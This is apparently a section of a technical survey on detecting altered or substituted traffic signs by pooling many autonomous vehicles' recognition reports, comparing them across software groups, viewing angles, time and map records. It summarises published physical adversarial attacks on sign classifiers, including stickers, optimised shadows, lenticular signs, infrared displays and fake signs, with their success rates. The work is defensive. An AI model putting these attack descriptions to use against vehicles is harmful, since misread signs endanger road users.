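More reports don't help when something harmless makes many vehicles misread the same sign. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists glare, dirt and raindrops on the lens, along with graffiti and stickers, as causes of misreadings. Reports from other vehicles can correct an error caused by a raindrop on one lens, but dirt on the sign affects every vehicle. If one sign in 1,000 were so dirty or overgrown that vehicles read it correctly only 40 percent of the time, the network would contain 1,000 such signs and ten perturbed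 ones. Reports on the dirty or overgrown signs would pass even the strictest threshold, because the test compares only two explanations and "intact and clean" fits the reports worse.

The aggregator therefore has to include poor condition as a third explanation. Dirt probably causes many missed detections and scatters the wrong readings over several sign types, while a targeted perturbation concentrates them on one type, but no published fleet data confirm this. A road authority would want to know about the 1,000 dirty signs, though not as a security alert.

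An operator also has to find out how often the running system is wrong. This is much easier for false alarms than for missed alterations, because inspections expose false alarms but nobody inspects a sign that raised no alarm. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined a related problem for a safety monitor inside one vehicle. They note that successive decisions by one monitor are at best approximately independent. They also found that counting failures without separating false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. An aggregator should therefore count the two errors separately, and its operator would need to run tests with altered signs to measure the misses.

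### Voting over frames in VisionGuard\*

The closest published experiment to this kind of pooling combined frames from one camera. In *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) used a majority vote over those frames to decide whether a sign had been attacked. They called the method VisionGuard\*.

It builds on VisionGuard, a detector for single images. VisionGuard gives the classifier an image of a sign and then a brightened copy. A change in brightness should barely affect how the classifier reads an ordinary sign, but it often disrupts the effect of adversarial stickers. The detector measures how far the classifier's probabilities shift between the two images. For the probabilities $g_c$ before and $g'_c$ after brightening, this measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

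$$D(g,g')=\sum_c g_c\log\frac{g_c}{g'_c}$$

VisionGuard calculates it in both directions, takes the smaller value and flags the image as adversarial if that value exceeds a threshold. VisionGuard\* then calls the sign adversarial if at least half of the most recent frames were flagged. This vote doesn't use the sign type that the classifier read.

Kaur and colleagues proved a relative of Condorcet's theorem for this vote. If the detector is right on a single frame with probability $\hat p$ above one half, and its errors in different frames are independent, the vote is more accurate than a single frame whenever the number of frames *L* satisfies

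$$L>\frac{2\,[\ln 2-\ln(1-\hat p)]}{(2\hat p-1)^2}$$

The formula gives ten frames for a detector that is right 90 percent of the time and 81 for one that is right 60 percent of the time. (A caption in the paper gives half these values.) The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, since in Condorcet's setting three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time already do better than one.

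The team used a smartphone to film stop, yield and speed limit 35 signs in daylight, both clean and with stickers designed by the method of Eykholt and colleagues. Each video lasted about 12 seconds at 30 frames a second, starting about 15 metres from the sign. The table gives the average percentage of frames that VisionGuard\* judged correctly with LISA-CNN as the classifier. The last column shows how often LISA-CNN identified the sign type correctly.

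| Sign | Single frame | Last 10 frames | All frames so far | LISA-CNN correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop | 87.4% | 88.6% | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| Clean speed limit 35 | 85.4% | 87.4% | 98.6% | 93.8% |
| Clean yield | 92.6% | 97.0% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Altered stop | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 1.6% |
| Altered speed limit 35 | 95.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.5% |
| Altered yield | 86.3% | 89.8% | 83.3% | 22.3% |

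For the altered stop sign, the vote on flags detected the attack almost every time. A vote on sign types would have produced the type the attacker chose, because LISA-CNN read the sign correctly in only 1.6 percent of frames.

Voting also made a poor detector worse, as Condorcet's theorem predicts when accuracy is below one half. The team tried the same vote with a detector designed for digital noise instead of stickers. On the altered speed limit sign, that detector was right in 34 percent of single frames, but the vote across all frames was right only 11.2 percent of the time.

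Frames of the clean stop sign appear to have been far from independent. If errors had been independent, a ten-frame window should have raised accuracy from 87.4 percent per frame to above 99 percent, but accuracy rose only to 88.6 percent. Part of the gap may arise because these figures are averages across videos, some of which may have been much harder than others. But successive frames are also nearly the same picture. A camera that covers at most 15 metres in about 360 frames moves about 4 centimetres between frames, with the same lens, light and classifier. Kaur and colleagues assumed independence in their proof and did not test it.

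Separate vehicles pass a sign at different times, in different lanes and often with different cameras and software. Their chance errors should therefore be closer to independent than those of frames from one vehicle's video, although vehicles with the same classifier can still share an error. All 360 frames of such a video would count as a single report.

VisionGuard could still contribute to pooling if vehicles sent its flag along with their reading. At the threshold the team chose for LISA-CNN, it flagged 80 percent of altered images and 19 percent of clean ones in the calibration set. At those rates, a flag would multiply the odds of tampering by about 4. The flag would not be independent of the same vehicle's reading, so the aggregator would need the joint probability of the two instead of multiplying the odds by both factors. The check took 0.018 seconds per image on the team's computer.

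### Experiments with several vehicles

No published experiment appears to pool several vehicles' classifications of an altered sign. Most work on voting in sign recognition combines several classifiers within one system, as *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) does.

Experiments with several vehicles under attack come from research on collaborative perception, in which nearby vehicles share sensor data to detect objects such as other cars. *Among Us* (2023) tested a consensus method on simulated lidar data from up to six vehicles at an intersection, with some vehicles sending manipulated data. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) uses Bayesian inference for the harder case in which no vehicle is trustworthy. Both try to identify vehicles that send false data, but when a sign has been altered, every vehicle may accurately report what its classifier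 read.

*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) is closer to that situation, although it also uses lidar. The attacker places an object by the road that misleads the sensor from only one angle. One honest vehicle then contradicts the others, and the defence wrongly marks that vehicle as untrustworthy. An aggregator that discarded outvoted sign readings as faulty would make a similar mistake and lose the reports that could reveal a perturbation.

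## Measuring agreement between vehicles

To calculate a likelihood ratio, an aggregator has to estimate how vehicles would read an altered sign, and it rarely has good data for that. Most measures of agreement avoid this problem because they need only the reports. All of them describe *inter-vehicle consistency*, the degree to which different vehicles' reports about the same sign agree.

### Sixty reports about one stop sign

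Suppose 60 vehicles report on a stop sign, 30 from each of two *software groups*. Vehicles in a software group run the same recognition software on the same kind of camera. The table gives illustrative reports for three states of the sign.

| State of the sign | Group A: "stop" | Group B: "stop" | All: "stop" | All: "limit 80" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 57 | 3 |
| Perturbed | 28 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 34 | 26 |
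| Substituted by an 80 plate | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 3 | 57 |

In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of reports, $n_k$ is the number that name type $k$, and $p_k=n_k/n$ is that type's share.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of reports that name the most common sign type, $\max_k p_k$. It is 0.95 for the intact sign and 0.57 for the perturbed one. It does not depend on whether the other reports name one wrong type or many.

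*Pairwise agreement* is the probability that two different reports, picked at random, name the same type:

$$A=\frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Pairwise agreement is (57 × 56 + 3 × 2) / (60 × 59), or 0.90, for the intact sign and 0.50 for the perturbed sign. If the perturbed sign's 26 wrong reports were spread evenly over 13 types, its pairwise agreement would fall to 0.32.

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable a single report is:

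$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 bits if all the reports agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two types. The intact sign has an entropy of 0.29 bits and the perturbed sign 0.99. If the perturbed sign's wrong reports were spread evenly over 13 types, its entropy would be 2.59 bits. An aggregator that sent inspectors to the signs with the highest entropy would therefore prioritize signs with scattered misreadings, which may only be dirty, over signs altered to produce one particular error.

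Some agreement arises by chance. If nearly all signs in a region are speed limit 80 signs, two vehicles that guessed would usually agree. *Fleiss' kappa*, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar A-A_e}{1-A_e},\qquad A_e=\sum_k q_k^2$$

Here $\bar A$ is the average pairwise agreement over many signs, and $q_k$ is the share of type $k$ among all reports on those signs. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

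Kappa is useless when all the reports concern one sign, because the formula then always gives −1/(*n* − 1), which is −0.017 for 60 reports, whatever the vehicles read. The aggregator can instead calculate $A_e$ from a whole region's reports and use one sign's agreement as $\bar A$. If half the region's reports say "stop" and half say "limit 80", the intact sign then scores 0.81 and the perturbed sign 0. But if one type makes up 90 percent of the region's reports, the intact sign scores only 0.46 with the same 57 and 3 reports. With 40 equally common types, chance agreement is 0.025, so correcting for it barely changes the score.

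A *goodness-of-fit test* compares the reports with those expected from an intact sign. The expected number for each type, $E_k$, is $n$ times the entry in the confusion matrix row for that sign. Pearson's chi-squared statistic adds up the differences:

$$X^2=\sum_k\frac{(n_k-E_k)^2}{E_k}$$

If vehicles read intact stop signs correctly 95 percent of the time, the expected counts for 60 reports are 57 "stop" and 3 other. Measured against these counts, the intact sign scores 0 and the perturbed sign scores 186. Only one intact sign in 10,000 should score above 15.1 by chance.

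That last figure is too optimistic here, because the chi-squared approximation becomes unreliable when an expected number is below about five. Ten wrong reports out of 60 would exceed the limit, but about seven in 10,000 intact signs get ten or more. An exact binomial calculation sets the limit at 12 wrong reports. The test also needs the right confusion matrix, which may differ between software groups.

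| Measure | Intact | Perturbed | Substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest type | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Entropy, in bits | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Chance-corrected agreement, two equally common types | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Chi-squared, against the row for the commonest reading | 0 | 186 | 0 |
| Chi-squared, against the row for "stop" | 0 | 186 | 1,023 |

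Only the measure in the last row distinguishes the substituted sign from an intact one, and to use it, the aggregator needs a reference record showing that a stop sign belongs there. The other measures give the same result if "stop" and "limit 80" are swapped. Agreement can therefore expose a perturbation that affects software groups differently, but not a clean substitution or a perturbation that makes nearly every vehicle report the same wrong type.

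### Agreement within and between software groups

Low agreement alone does not show whether software groups differ. Suppose dirt on the stop sign causes 13 of the 30 vehicles in each group to misread it as "limit 80". The totals are 34 and 26, exactly as for the perturbed sign, so every measure in the table gives the same value for both. Calculating pairwise agreement separately within and between groups distinguishes the two cases.

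| State of the sign | All pairs | Within group A | Within group B | Between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Perturbed | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Dirty | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

At the perturbed sign, vehicles mostly agree with others in their own group and disagree with vehicles in the other group. At the dirty sign, agreement does not depend on the group. Real dirt may not affect two classifiers this evenly, so a difference between groups is evidence of a perturbation but not proof.

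A chi-squared test can also check whether the difference between groups could be due to chance. Each group's expected number of "stop" reports is now its share of the total, 17 of 34. The perturbed sign scores 32.9, well above the limit of 15.1, and the dirty sign scores 0. This test does not need the confusion matrix, but it assumes that both groups read an intact stop sign about equally well. If one group has always had trouble reading stop signs in shade, the aggregator should compare that group's reports with the group's usual error rate.

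### Altered signs and commercial vehicles

Comparing software groups is useful only if real vehicles react differently to the same alteration. The best evidence comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which tested alterations from earlier academic papers on four commercial vehicle models. The researchers used stop signs and one other type of sign, and made three runs with each combination of vehicle, sign and alteration. They drove at 5 miles an hour on a rooftop car park. All the alterations aimed to hide a sign from the vehicle, so a success meant that the vehicle displayed no sign rather than a wrong one.

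The alteration had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two both involved the same vehicle model and the stop sign, and must have succeeded in all three runs, since the average success rate across all 30 combinations was 6.67 percent. The average in the original papers was 51.6 percent.

This is partly because three of the four models memorised signs they had detected. Such a system keeps showing a sign to the driver even if it detects the sign in a few frames and then loses it, so an alteration has to hide the sign throughout the approach. If an alteration hides the sign in 90 percent of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance that it hides the sign in all of 30 frames is only about 4 percent. Real frames are not independent, so the true chance would be higher, but the success rate per frame still greatly overstates the effect on the vehicle.

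The results do not show that commercial vehicles are safe from these alterations. An alteration that works on 30 percent of passes would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The low speed may also have helped the vehicles. At 5 miles an hour, a camera records ten times as many frames of a sign as at 50, and each frame is another chance to detect the sign.

The measures above can miss alterations that hide signs. If all 30 vehicles in group A report "stop" and all 30 in group B report nothing, the reports received agree completely. The aggregator therefore has to count "no reading" as a separate type of report, which lowers pairwise agreement in this example to 0.49.

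Each software group should also be analysed separately, because an alteration can affect some models more than others. Suppose 60 vehicles pass an altered stop sign. The 6 that run one model all miss it, and the other 54 miss it at the usual rate of 10 percent, so about 11 vehicles report nothing. At an intact sign, 11 or more of the 60 would miss it by chance about 3 percent of the time, which is too often to justify an alarm. But all 6 vehicles in the affected group would miss an intact sign by chance only once in a million times.

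Memory has the opposite effect on false signs. If one misleading frame can put a sign into the vehicle's memory, an object that resembles a sign in only some frames may be enough to fool the system. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a later test of this kind on two commercial vehicles from leading brands. On a sunny afternoon, the researchers drove past made-up signs designed to make the systems display a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign. They made ten runs per scenario and cleared the system's memory between runs. The false sign appeared on the display in 97 percent of runs overall.

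The made-up signs in the later test worked on both models. The 2024 measurements, by contrast, suggest that an alteration rarely affects more than one model, so vehicles should disagree. The later result comes from only two vehicles, which did not face all the same signs. If 97 percent of a mixed fleet reported the same false sign, pairwise agreement would be about 0.94, higher than at the intact stop sign in the example. The aggregator would then have to treat the false sign like a substitution and check whether the authority had installed anything there.

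Stickers still affect newer classifiers unevenly. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers used the method of Eykholt and colleagues to attach two printed bars to a real speed limit 35 sign. They photographed it from four distances and gave each photograph to four classifiers. The ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of the 16 cases, and in 12 after training with the researchers' defence. The longest distance was 4.58 metres, closer than a passing vehicle usually gets, and the test used single photographs rather than passes by vehicles.

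The gap between 6 and 12 correct readings suggests that giving the improved software to only half a fleet could help reveal alterations that still threaten the other half. A perturbation that had misled most of the vehicles would start to make the updated and older vehicles disagree.

### Signs that change with angle, camera and light

Viewing angle, as well as software, can make a fleet's vehicles disagree about a sign. A lenticular sign is covered with a sheet of fine lenses that shows one of two pictures, depending on the viewing angle. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) made three such signs and photographed them indoors from 1.9 metres away. Their classifier read one sign as speed limit 60 at a viewing angle of 8 degrees, but as "no passing" at 25 and 33 degrees. Its readings of the other two signs changed in the same way, and its confidence was 1.0 each time.

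In each photograph, the classifier correctly identified the picture visible to the camera, so comparing readings between software groups would not reveal the tampering. The aggregator has to compare readings from different viewing angles instead. With the team's lenses, two viewers should see different pictures if their angles differ by 12.5 to 25 degrees. For example, if two lanes pass 5 and 12 metres to the side of a sign, cameras 20 metres away along the road view it at 14 and 31 degrees, a difference of 17 degrees. If the picture changes with horizontal viewing angle, the two lanes could produce different readings.

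The signs in the experiment changed with camera height. A truck's camera might be 1.2 metres higher than a car's, but this makes a difference of 12.5 degrees only within about 5 metres of the sign, when the sign has usually left the camera's view. Cars and trucks would therefore seldom read the sign differently because of camera height. However, a sign that changes with side-to-side viewing angle could change during a single pass, because the angle from the nearer lane grows from about 6 degrees at 50 metres to 24 degrees at 11 metres. One vehicle's software may treat this as an ordinary unstable reading. If many vehicles' readings change at the same distance, the sign is the more likely cause.

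The effect of other alterations depends on the camera. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, placed a rotating infrared display in front of a sign. People cannot see its light, but a camera without an infrared filter records a bright pattern over the sign. The team propose infrared filters as a defence. In a mixed fleet, vehicles with these filters should still read the sign correctly, which would make camera model the most useful way to group the reports.

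The effect also varied with distance and light. The table gives the share of video frames in which two classifiers misread a 30 km/h sign when the display showed one pattern.

| Classifier | Light | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Indoor daytime test | 3.3% | 76.7% | 100% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Night | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small | Indoor daytime test | 4.1% | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |
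| ConvNeXt small | Night | 87.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures come from a stationary camera rather than vehicles in traffic, and the team did not test a commercial system. They could not test the display in bright daylight because the camera's exposure is then too short to capture the whole pattern. Still, the daytime rows show how two vehicles with identical software could send different reports. If one settles on its reading at 15 metres and the other at 5, the first will probably be wrong and the second right.

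Kühr and colleagues point out that a vehicle may recognise the sign correctly only when it has little time left to react. The vehicle's report would then look normal unless it also included the first confident reading and the distance from the sign at that moment.

The display can be switched on and off remotely. When its lights were off, the two classifiers read the signs correctly in nearly every frame, even while the display was rotating. Pooling reports over a whole day could therefore weaken the evidence of an alteration that works for only a few hours at night. An inspector who visits at noon may also find a sign that cameras read correctly, so the aggregator should give inspectors the hours in which the reports conflicted.

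Splitting the reports by every attribute at once would leave too few in each group. Two software groups, three distances, two lanes, two halves of the day, and dry or wet weather make 48 combinations, so 60 reports would average little more than one per combination. Comparing one attribute at a time across all 60 reports is more practical. Each additional comparison adds a chance of a false alarm, so with five comparisons the chi-squared limit for two groups rises from 15.1 to about 18.2. The perturbed sign's score of 32.9 is still well above this limit.

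The attributes may also be correlated. Trucks tend to have different cameras from cars and to stay in the nearest lane, so an apparent difference between software groups may be caused by viewing angle. To separate the two effects, the aggregator needs some vehicles that run the same software in different lanes, or different software in the same lane.

### Glare, dirt and wear

Harmless causes can lower agreement as much as tampering does. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Joshi, Koda and Phadke, reports errors in 31.2 percent of cases when dirt, graffiti or vegetation covered part of the view, and in 34.7 percent with artificial adversarial patches. An error rate of about a third therefore gives almost no indication of its cause. The figures come from a computer-vision test on many video frames from several sources, not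 from a fleet, and the researchers checked only 15 scenarios by physically recapturing the images.

Weather and darkness affect many signs at once. In a 2025 preprint, Joshi and colleagues report that an ordinary detector scored 73.5 out of 100 on highways, 51.2 at night and 48.6 in rain. The score also covers traffic lights and drops when the detector misses an object, so it cannot be converted directly into a rate of wrong reports. But if rain lowered the share of correct readings from 95 to 85 percent, pairwise agreement would fall from about 0.90 to 0.75 or less at every sign in the area. An aggregator with one fixed threshold could raise hundreds of alarms in a storm. It should compare each sign with others of the same type in the same weather.

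Each cause should leave a different pattern over time. The patterns below follow from how each cause works, and nobody appears to have tested them on fleet data.

| Cause | Reports that change | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt or drops on one lens | One vehicle's, at many signs | Lasts until the lens is clean |
| Low sun | Those from one direction of travel | Returns at a similar hour on clear days and shifts with the season |
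| Rain, fog or snowfall | Most vehicles', at many signs | Starts and ends with the weather |
| Dirt or branches on the sign | Most groups', at one sign | Builds up over weeks and may end after rain or pruning |
| Fading | Most groups', at one sign | Worsens over months or years |
| Stickers | Some software groups' more than others', at one sign | Starts suddenly and then persists |
| Infrared display | Those from certain cameras, at one sign | Starts and stops suddenly, mainly in dim light or darkness |
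| Software update | One software group's, at many signs | Starts as vehicles install the update |

Very short disturbances should hardly affect pooled reports. According to the preprint, natural disturbances last 2.8 seconds on average. This figure may be unreliable, because the preprint describes video sequences of about 15 seconds, while the later journal version describes one-second clips. But even if the true average were ten times as long, a disturbance would rarely affect two reports in a row on a road with 40 reports a day, because the reports arrive about 36 minutes apart.

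How suddenly the errors begin is one of the most useful clues to tampering. Suppose a sign that gets 40 reports a day goes from 5 percent wrong readings to 43 percent, the share at the perturbed sign in the example. Fading over 100 days would raise the expected number of wrong reports by only 0.15 each day, while stickers attached overnight would raise it from 2 to about 17 the next day. A CUSUM chart would raise an alarm in both cases, and the earlier reports would show whether the change was gradual or sudden.

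A sudden change does not prove tampering either. A collision can bend a sign, wet snow can stick to one plate and not the next, and someone may spray graffiti on a sign without thinking about cameras. Graffiti stays on a sign, as a deliberate perturbation does, and may affect some classifiers more than others, so even a complete history of reports might not separate the two. The sign types that vehicles wrongly report can help, but they are not conclusive. In the daytime tests with the largest infrared display, "no vehicles" was the most common wrong reading in 21 of 32 combinations of sign, classifier, pattern and distance, even though the team had not aimed for any particular type.

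An image of the sign would often settle the matter, but people can disagree about images too. For the journal version of their study, Joshi and colleagues had two annotators check 600 video sequences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.73 on whether and how the view was degraded and 0.89 on the boxes around signs and lights. Inspectors who label the causes of past alarms will probably make similar errors, which limits how well an aggregator can learn to separate dirt from tampering.

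## Comparing the fleet's reading with maps and earlier passes

If someone bolts a speed limit 80 plate over a speed limit 30 sign, vehicles send the same reports as they would if the authority had raised the limit. The aggregator can find the substitution only by comparing those reports with a reference record.

A road authority's inventory is the best record because it lists the signs the authority ordered, although a clerk may enter a change late or wrongly. A commercial map lists the signs that surveyors or vehicles last found, and the fleet's earlier readings show what its vehicles saw on previous passes. Both can include a tampered sign if someone altered it before it was recorded.

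The comparison takes five steps:

1. The aggregator matches the reports to one entry in the record.
2. It works out what the plate now shows. By the confusion matrix in the first section, an 80 plate is about 24 times as likely as a 30 plate to produce a reading of 80. If one plate in 10,000 differs from the record in this way, five such readings in a row raise the probability of a difference above 99 percent.
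3. It compares the type on the plate with the type in the record.
4. If they differ, it looks for a lawful explanation, such as a work order, a registered work zone or an outdated entry.
5. If it finds none, it requests images and alerts the authority.

Establishing what the plate shows takes only a handful of reports. Finding out why it differs from the record is much harder.

### Existence probability

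HERE's patent, *Updating Maps and Road Status*, deals with signs that appear or disappear. The server calculates an *existence probability*, the probability that a certain object stands at a certain place. Suppose $N$ vehicles pass and $n$ of them report the sign. If a vehicle reports an existing sign with probability $\varepsilon$ and a non-existent one with probability $f$, then

$$P(n\mid\text{exists})=\binom{N}{n}\varepsilon^{n}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-n},\qquad P(n\mid\text{absent})=\binom{N}{n}f^{n}(1-f)^{N-n}$$

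In the patent's example, a vehicle has a probability $\varepsilon$ of 0.95 of reporting a sign that exists and a probability $f$ of 0.01 of reporting one that doesn't. The chance that exactly two of three vehicles report the sign is then about 13 percent if it exists and 0.03 percent if it doesn't. If two of three do report it, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that the sign exists from a prior of 50 percent to 99.8 percent.

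The server then adds the sign to the map if the probability is above an upper threshold, such as 0.9, and removes it if the probability is below a lower one, such as 0.1. In between, it leaves the map unchanged and waits for readings from more vehicles. Each day's result becomes the next day's prior.

The inventors simulated a road with an average of one reporting car a day. Over 1,000 runs, the estimated probability that a sign was present reached 90 percent about five days after it appeared and fell to 10 percent about six days after it disappeared. Three cars a day shortened the delay. The patent contains no field data, so these figures show only how the formula behaves in simulation.

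The method would treat the substituted plate as two separate events, because the server can match reports by sign type. The 80 sign is new, so it starts from a general prior. If that prior is 1 percent, two sightings in a row raise the probability to about 99 percent, and the server adds the sign to the map. Removing the 30 sign takes longer. If 30 vehicles had reported it earlier, about 45 would have to pass without seeing it, unless the server limited how much old evidence it carried forward. The map would list both signs for a while and then only the 80. A tamper detector should link the two events, because a swapped plate makes one sign vanish as another appears on the same post.

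BMW's approach detects that a stretch of road has changed before working out what changed. Pannen and colleagues divided the road network into short sections called linklets. After each drive, a model made of decision trees uses the differences between the camera's detections and the map to estimate whether a section has changed. The server combines these estimates across the fleet and starts an update once the probability of change passes a threshold. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), a survey, notes that more vehicles can also bring less reliable data, and that researchers still need a better way to measure confidence in that data.

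An earlier method by the same group, as Lambert and Hays (2021) describe it in *Trust, but Verify*, estimated the vehicle's position in two ways at once. One estimate used satellite positions and the vehicle's own motion, and the other used that motion together with the lane markings and road edges the camera detected. Classifiers then used both estimates to predict whether the map was out of date. This method would miss a swapped plate, which changes neither lanes nor edges, but it could help confirm that roadworks are under way.

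### Five cases in the Shanghai study

*Incremental Crowd-Source Data Fusion and Map Update Method Based on Driving Data* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares detected signs with a map and distinguishes five cases. Each case can have a lawful cause or result from tampering.

| Case | Example of a lawful cause | Example of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None needed | An alteration too weak to change the readings |
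| New meaning | The authority raises a speed limit | Someone swaps the plate |
| Moved | A crew widens the road | Someone moves the sign to another junction |
| New | The authority adds a crossing | Someone puts up a false sign |
| Removed | A crew rebuilds the junction | Someone steals or covers the sign |

For each detection, the software looks for map signs within 30 metres and gives each candidate a score:

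$$P_{\text{match}}=P_{\text{semantic}}\times\cos\theta\times P_{\text{type}}\times(1-\delta)$$

Here $P_{\text{semantic}}$ is the confidence in the reading, $\theta$ is the angle between the viewing direction and the direction the sign faces, and $\delta$ is the relative error of the position estimate. $P_{\text{type}}$ is 1 if the types are identical, 0.6 if only a value such as the speed limit differs, 0.1 if the types differ but belong to the same broad category, and 0 if the categories also differ. A score of at least 0.1 counts as a match.

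A 30 sign that now reads 80 would usually pass. With a confidence of 0.9, an angle of 10 degrees and a position error of 10 percent, it scores 0.48, and the software then checks whether its meaning has changed. A stop sign that reads as a speed limit would almost never pass, because $P_{\text{type}}$ is at most 0.1 and the other factors only lower the score. The software would record a new speed limit sign and leave the stop sign without a match, so an aggregator would have to link the two to recognise tampering.

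The team drove 15 routes in Shanghai, 80 kilometres in total, with two recording devices. The map of the area contained 91 signs. The software failed to match 7.1 percent of the detections to their map signs and matched 1.2 percent to the wrong sign. To simulate new signs, the researchers deleted existing ones from the map and checked whether the software added them back. It found 58.24 percent of them, and 88.33 percent of the signs it added were correct. Combining several drives and using unchanged signs to correct positions cut the average position error from 7.50 to 3.69 metres.

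The study gives no results for signs with a new meaning or for removed signs, the two cases that matter most for substitution. Its *change layer* is still useful. This layer sits between the raw detections and the map, and the software uses it to store suspected changes and merge further detections into them. An aggregator could hold a suspicious sign in such a layer until the authority confirms it.

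### Voting with past images

Old photographs can also serve as a reference record. Etim and Szefer (2024), in *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, classified past Google Street View images of a sign along with the current image and took a majority vote. A vehicle could download the past images before it reached the sign.

The researchers used one current image each of a stop, pedestrian crossing, yield, merge and turn-right sign. They digitally added shadows, choosing the position and shape that best misled LISA-CNN, the classifier from the 2017 stop-sign experiments. It misread all five, with confidences between 78 and 94 percent. It correctly classified all 15 unaltered past images, three of each sign, taken between 2016 and 2022. The vote therefore gave the correct type for all five signs. A version of the classifier trained on shadowed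 images got only two of the five signs right.

This 100 percent success rate is weak evidence of the defence's strength. The vote uses three past images and one current image, so the current image can't change the result if the past three agree. Once LISA-CNN had read the 15 old images correctly, the vote was certain to succeed against shadows, stickers or any other alteration. In effect, the experiment tested whether the classifier could read old photographs. Five signs is also a very small sample, since a method that works 55 percent of the time would succeed on all five about one time in 20.

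The defence depends on the past images showing the unaltered sign, and the experiment did not test what happens when they don't. If one of the three past images shows the same alteration as the current image, the vote is tied at two to two, and if two do, the altered reading wins. Street View is unlikely to have captured short-lived tampering, because the gaps between images of each sign ranged from 8 to 33 months, with a median of 13. At the median gap, an alteration that stood for a month would have about an 8 percent chance of appearing in a photograph. A fleet's own images from the previous hour or week offer much less protection, because the alteration may already be in them.

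Old images also delay recognition of lawful changes. If the authority changed a limit from 30 to 80, the old images would outvote the new sign until the camera car had passed twice, which would take about two years at the same rate. Etim and Szefer acknowledge that signs can change lawfully or be too new to have past images. They suggest issuing a warning in such cases, which is a better use of the method than overruling the camera. The warning indicates only that the sign looks different from before, so someone still has to find out why.

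### Checks inside one vehicle

A vehicle can also compare its own reading with a stored record before acting on it. Nagao and Kashani (2020) propose four checks in *Systems and methods for avoiding misrecognition of traffic signs and signals*, a patent assigned to the car-parts maker DENSO. The first compares the image with the physical rules for that type of sign. A stop sign, for example, must be red and have eight sides and white letters. The second and third check whether the record contains such a sign at the vehicle's coordinates and at that place on the map. The fourth applies local customs and rules set by the developer, for example that highways have no stop signs or that residential speed limits do not exceed 25 miles an hour.

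General rules of this kind can catch some substitutions without a record of each sign. They would catch an 80 plate on a residential street, which breaks the speed rule, but would miss a 40 plate that replaced a 50 on a country road.

Nagao and Kashani assume that a mismatch means someone has hacked the vehicle, so their system switches off at least some of the automated functions until a workshop has serviced it. This response is harmful if the sign is at fault. On a road with 10,000 vehicles a day, if 5 percent had the system, one swapped plate could send 500 vehicles a day to the workshop. Pooling could prevent this. When many vehicles report a mismatch at one sign, the sign or the record is probably wrong, whereas mismatches that a single vehicle reports at many signs are probably caused by that vehicle.

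*Computer-Assisted or Autonomous Driving Traffic Sign Recognition Method and Apparatus* (2022), a patent application, proposes a more flexible check. The vehicle queries a remote service for the sign that belongs at the detected sign's position and height, and weighs any difference by the classifier's confidence. In one example, the classifier reads "no parking" with 98 percent confidence, but the service returns a stop sign. The vehicle then shows the driver the image and prompts them to identify the sign.

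The driver's answer helps to separate perturbation from substitution, as these three combinations show.

| Classifier | Driver | Record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 30 | Perturbation, dirt or an ordinary misreading |
| 80 | 80 | 30 | Substitution, lawful change or outdated record |
| 30 | 80 | 30 | Misreading of a sign that has changed |

In the last row, the vehicle would detect no mismatch and would not ask the driver. A fleet would still detect the change if most of its other vehicles read 80. Both documents describe inventors' proposals but include no test results, so they don't show how well the methods work.

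### Lawful changes and roadworks

When the fleet's reading differs from the record, a lawful change is usually a far more likely cause than tampering. Lambert and Hays provide the best available figures on how often roads change, based on thousands of hours of driving in six American cities by vehicles from the self-driving company Argo AI. They divided each city into 30-by-30-metre squares and counted permanent changes to lanes and pedestrian crossings. Over five months, 6.8 of every 1,000 regularly visited squares changed in Pittsburgh and 0.7 in Palo Alto. At any given moment, a vehicle had about a 5.5 in 100,000 chance of encountering a changed square. The counts exclude signs and highways, and Lambert and Hays note that temporary changes are much more frequent in cities.

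If signs changed as often as those squares in Pittsburgh, a network of one million signs would have about 45 lawful changes a day. If ten of those signs have false plates at any given time, and each plate stays up for 30 days, a new substitution appears every three days, so there are about 135 lawful changes for each substitution. With an alarm at every mismatch, less than 1 percent of alarms would be for substituted signs, even if vehicles never misread a sign.

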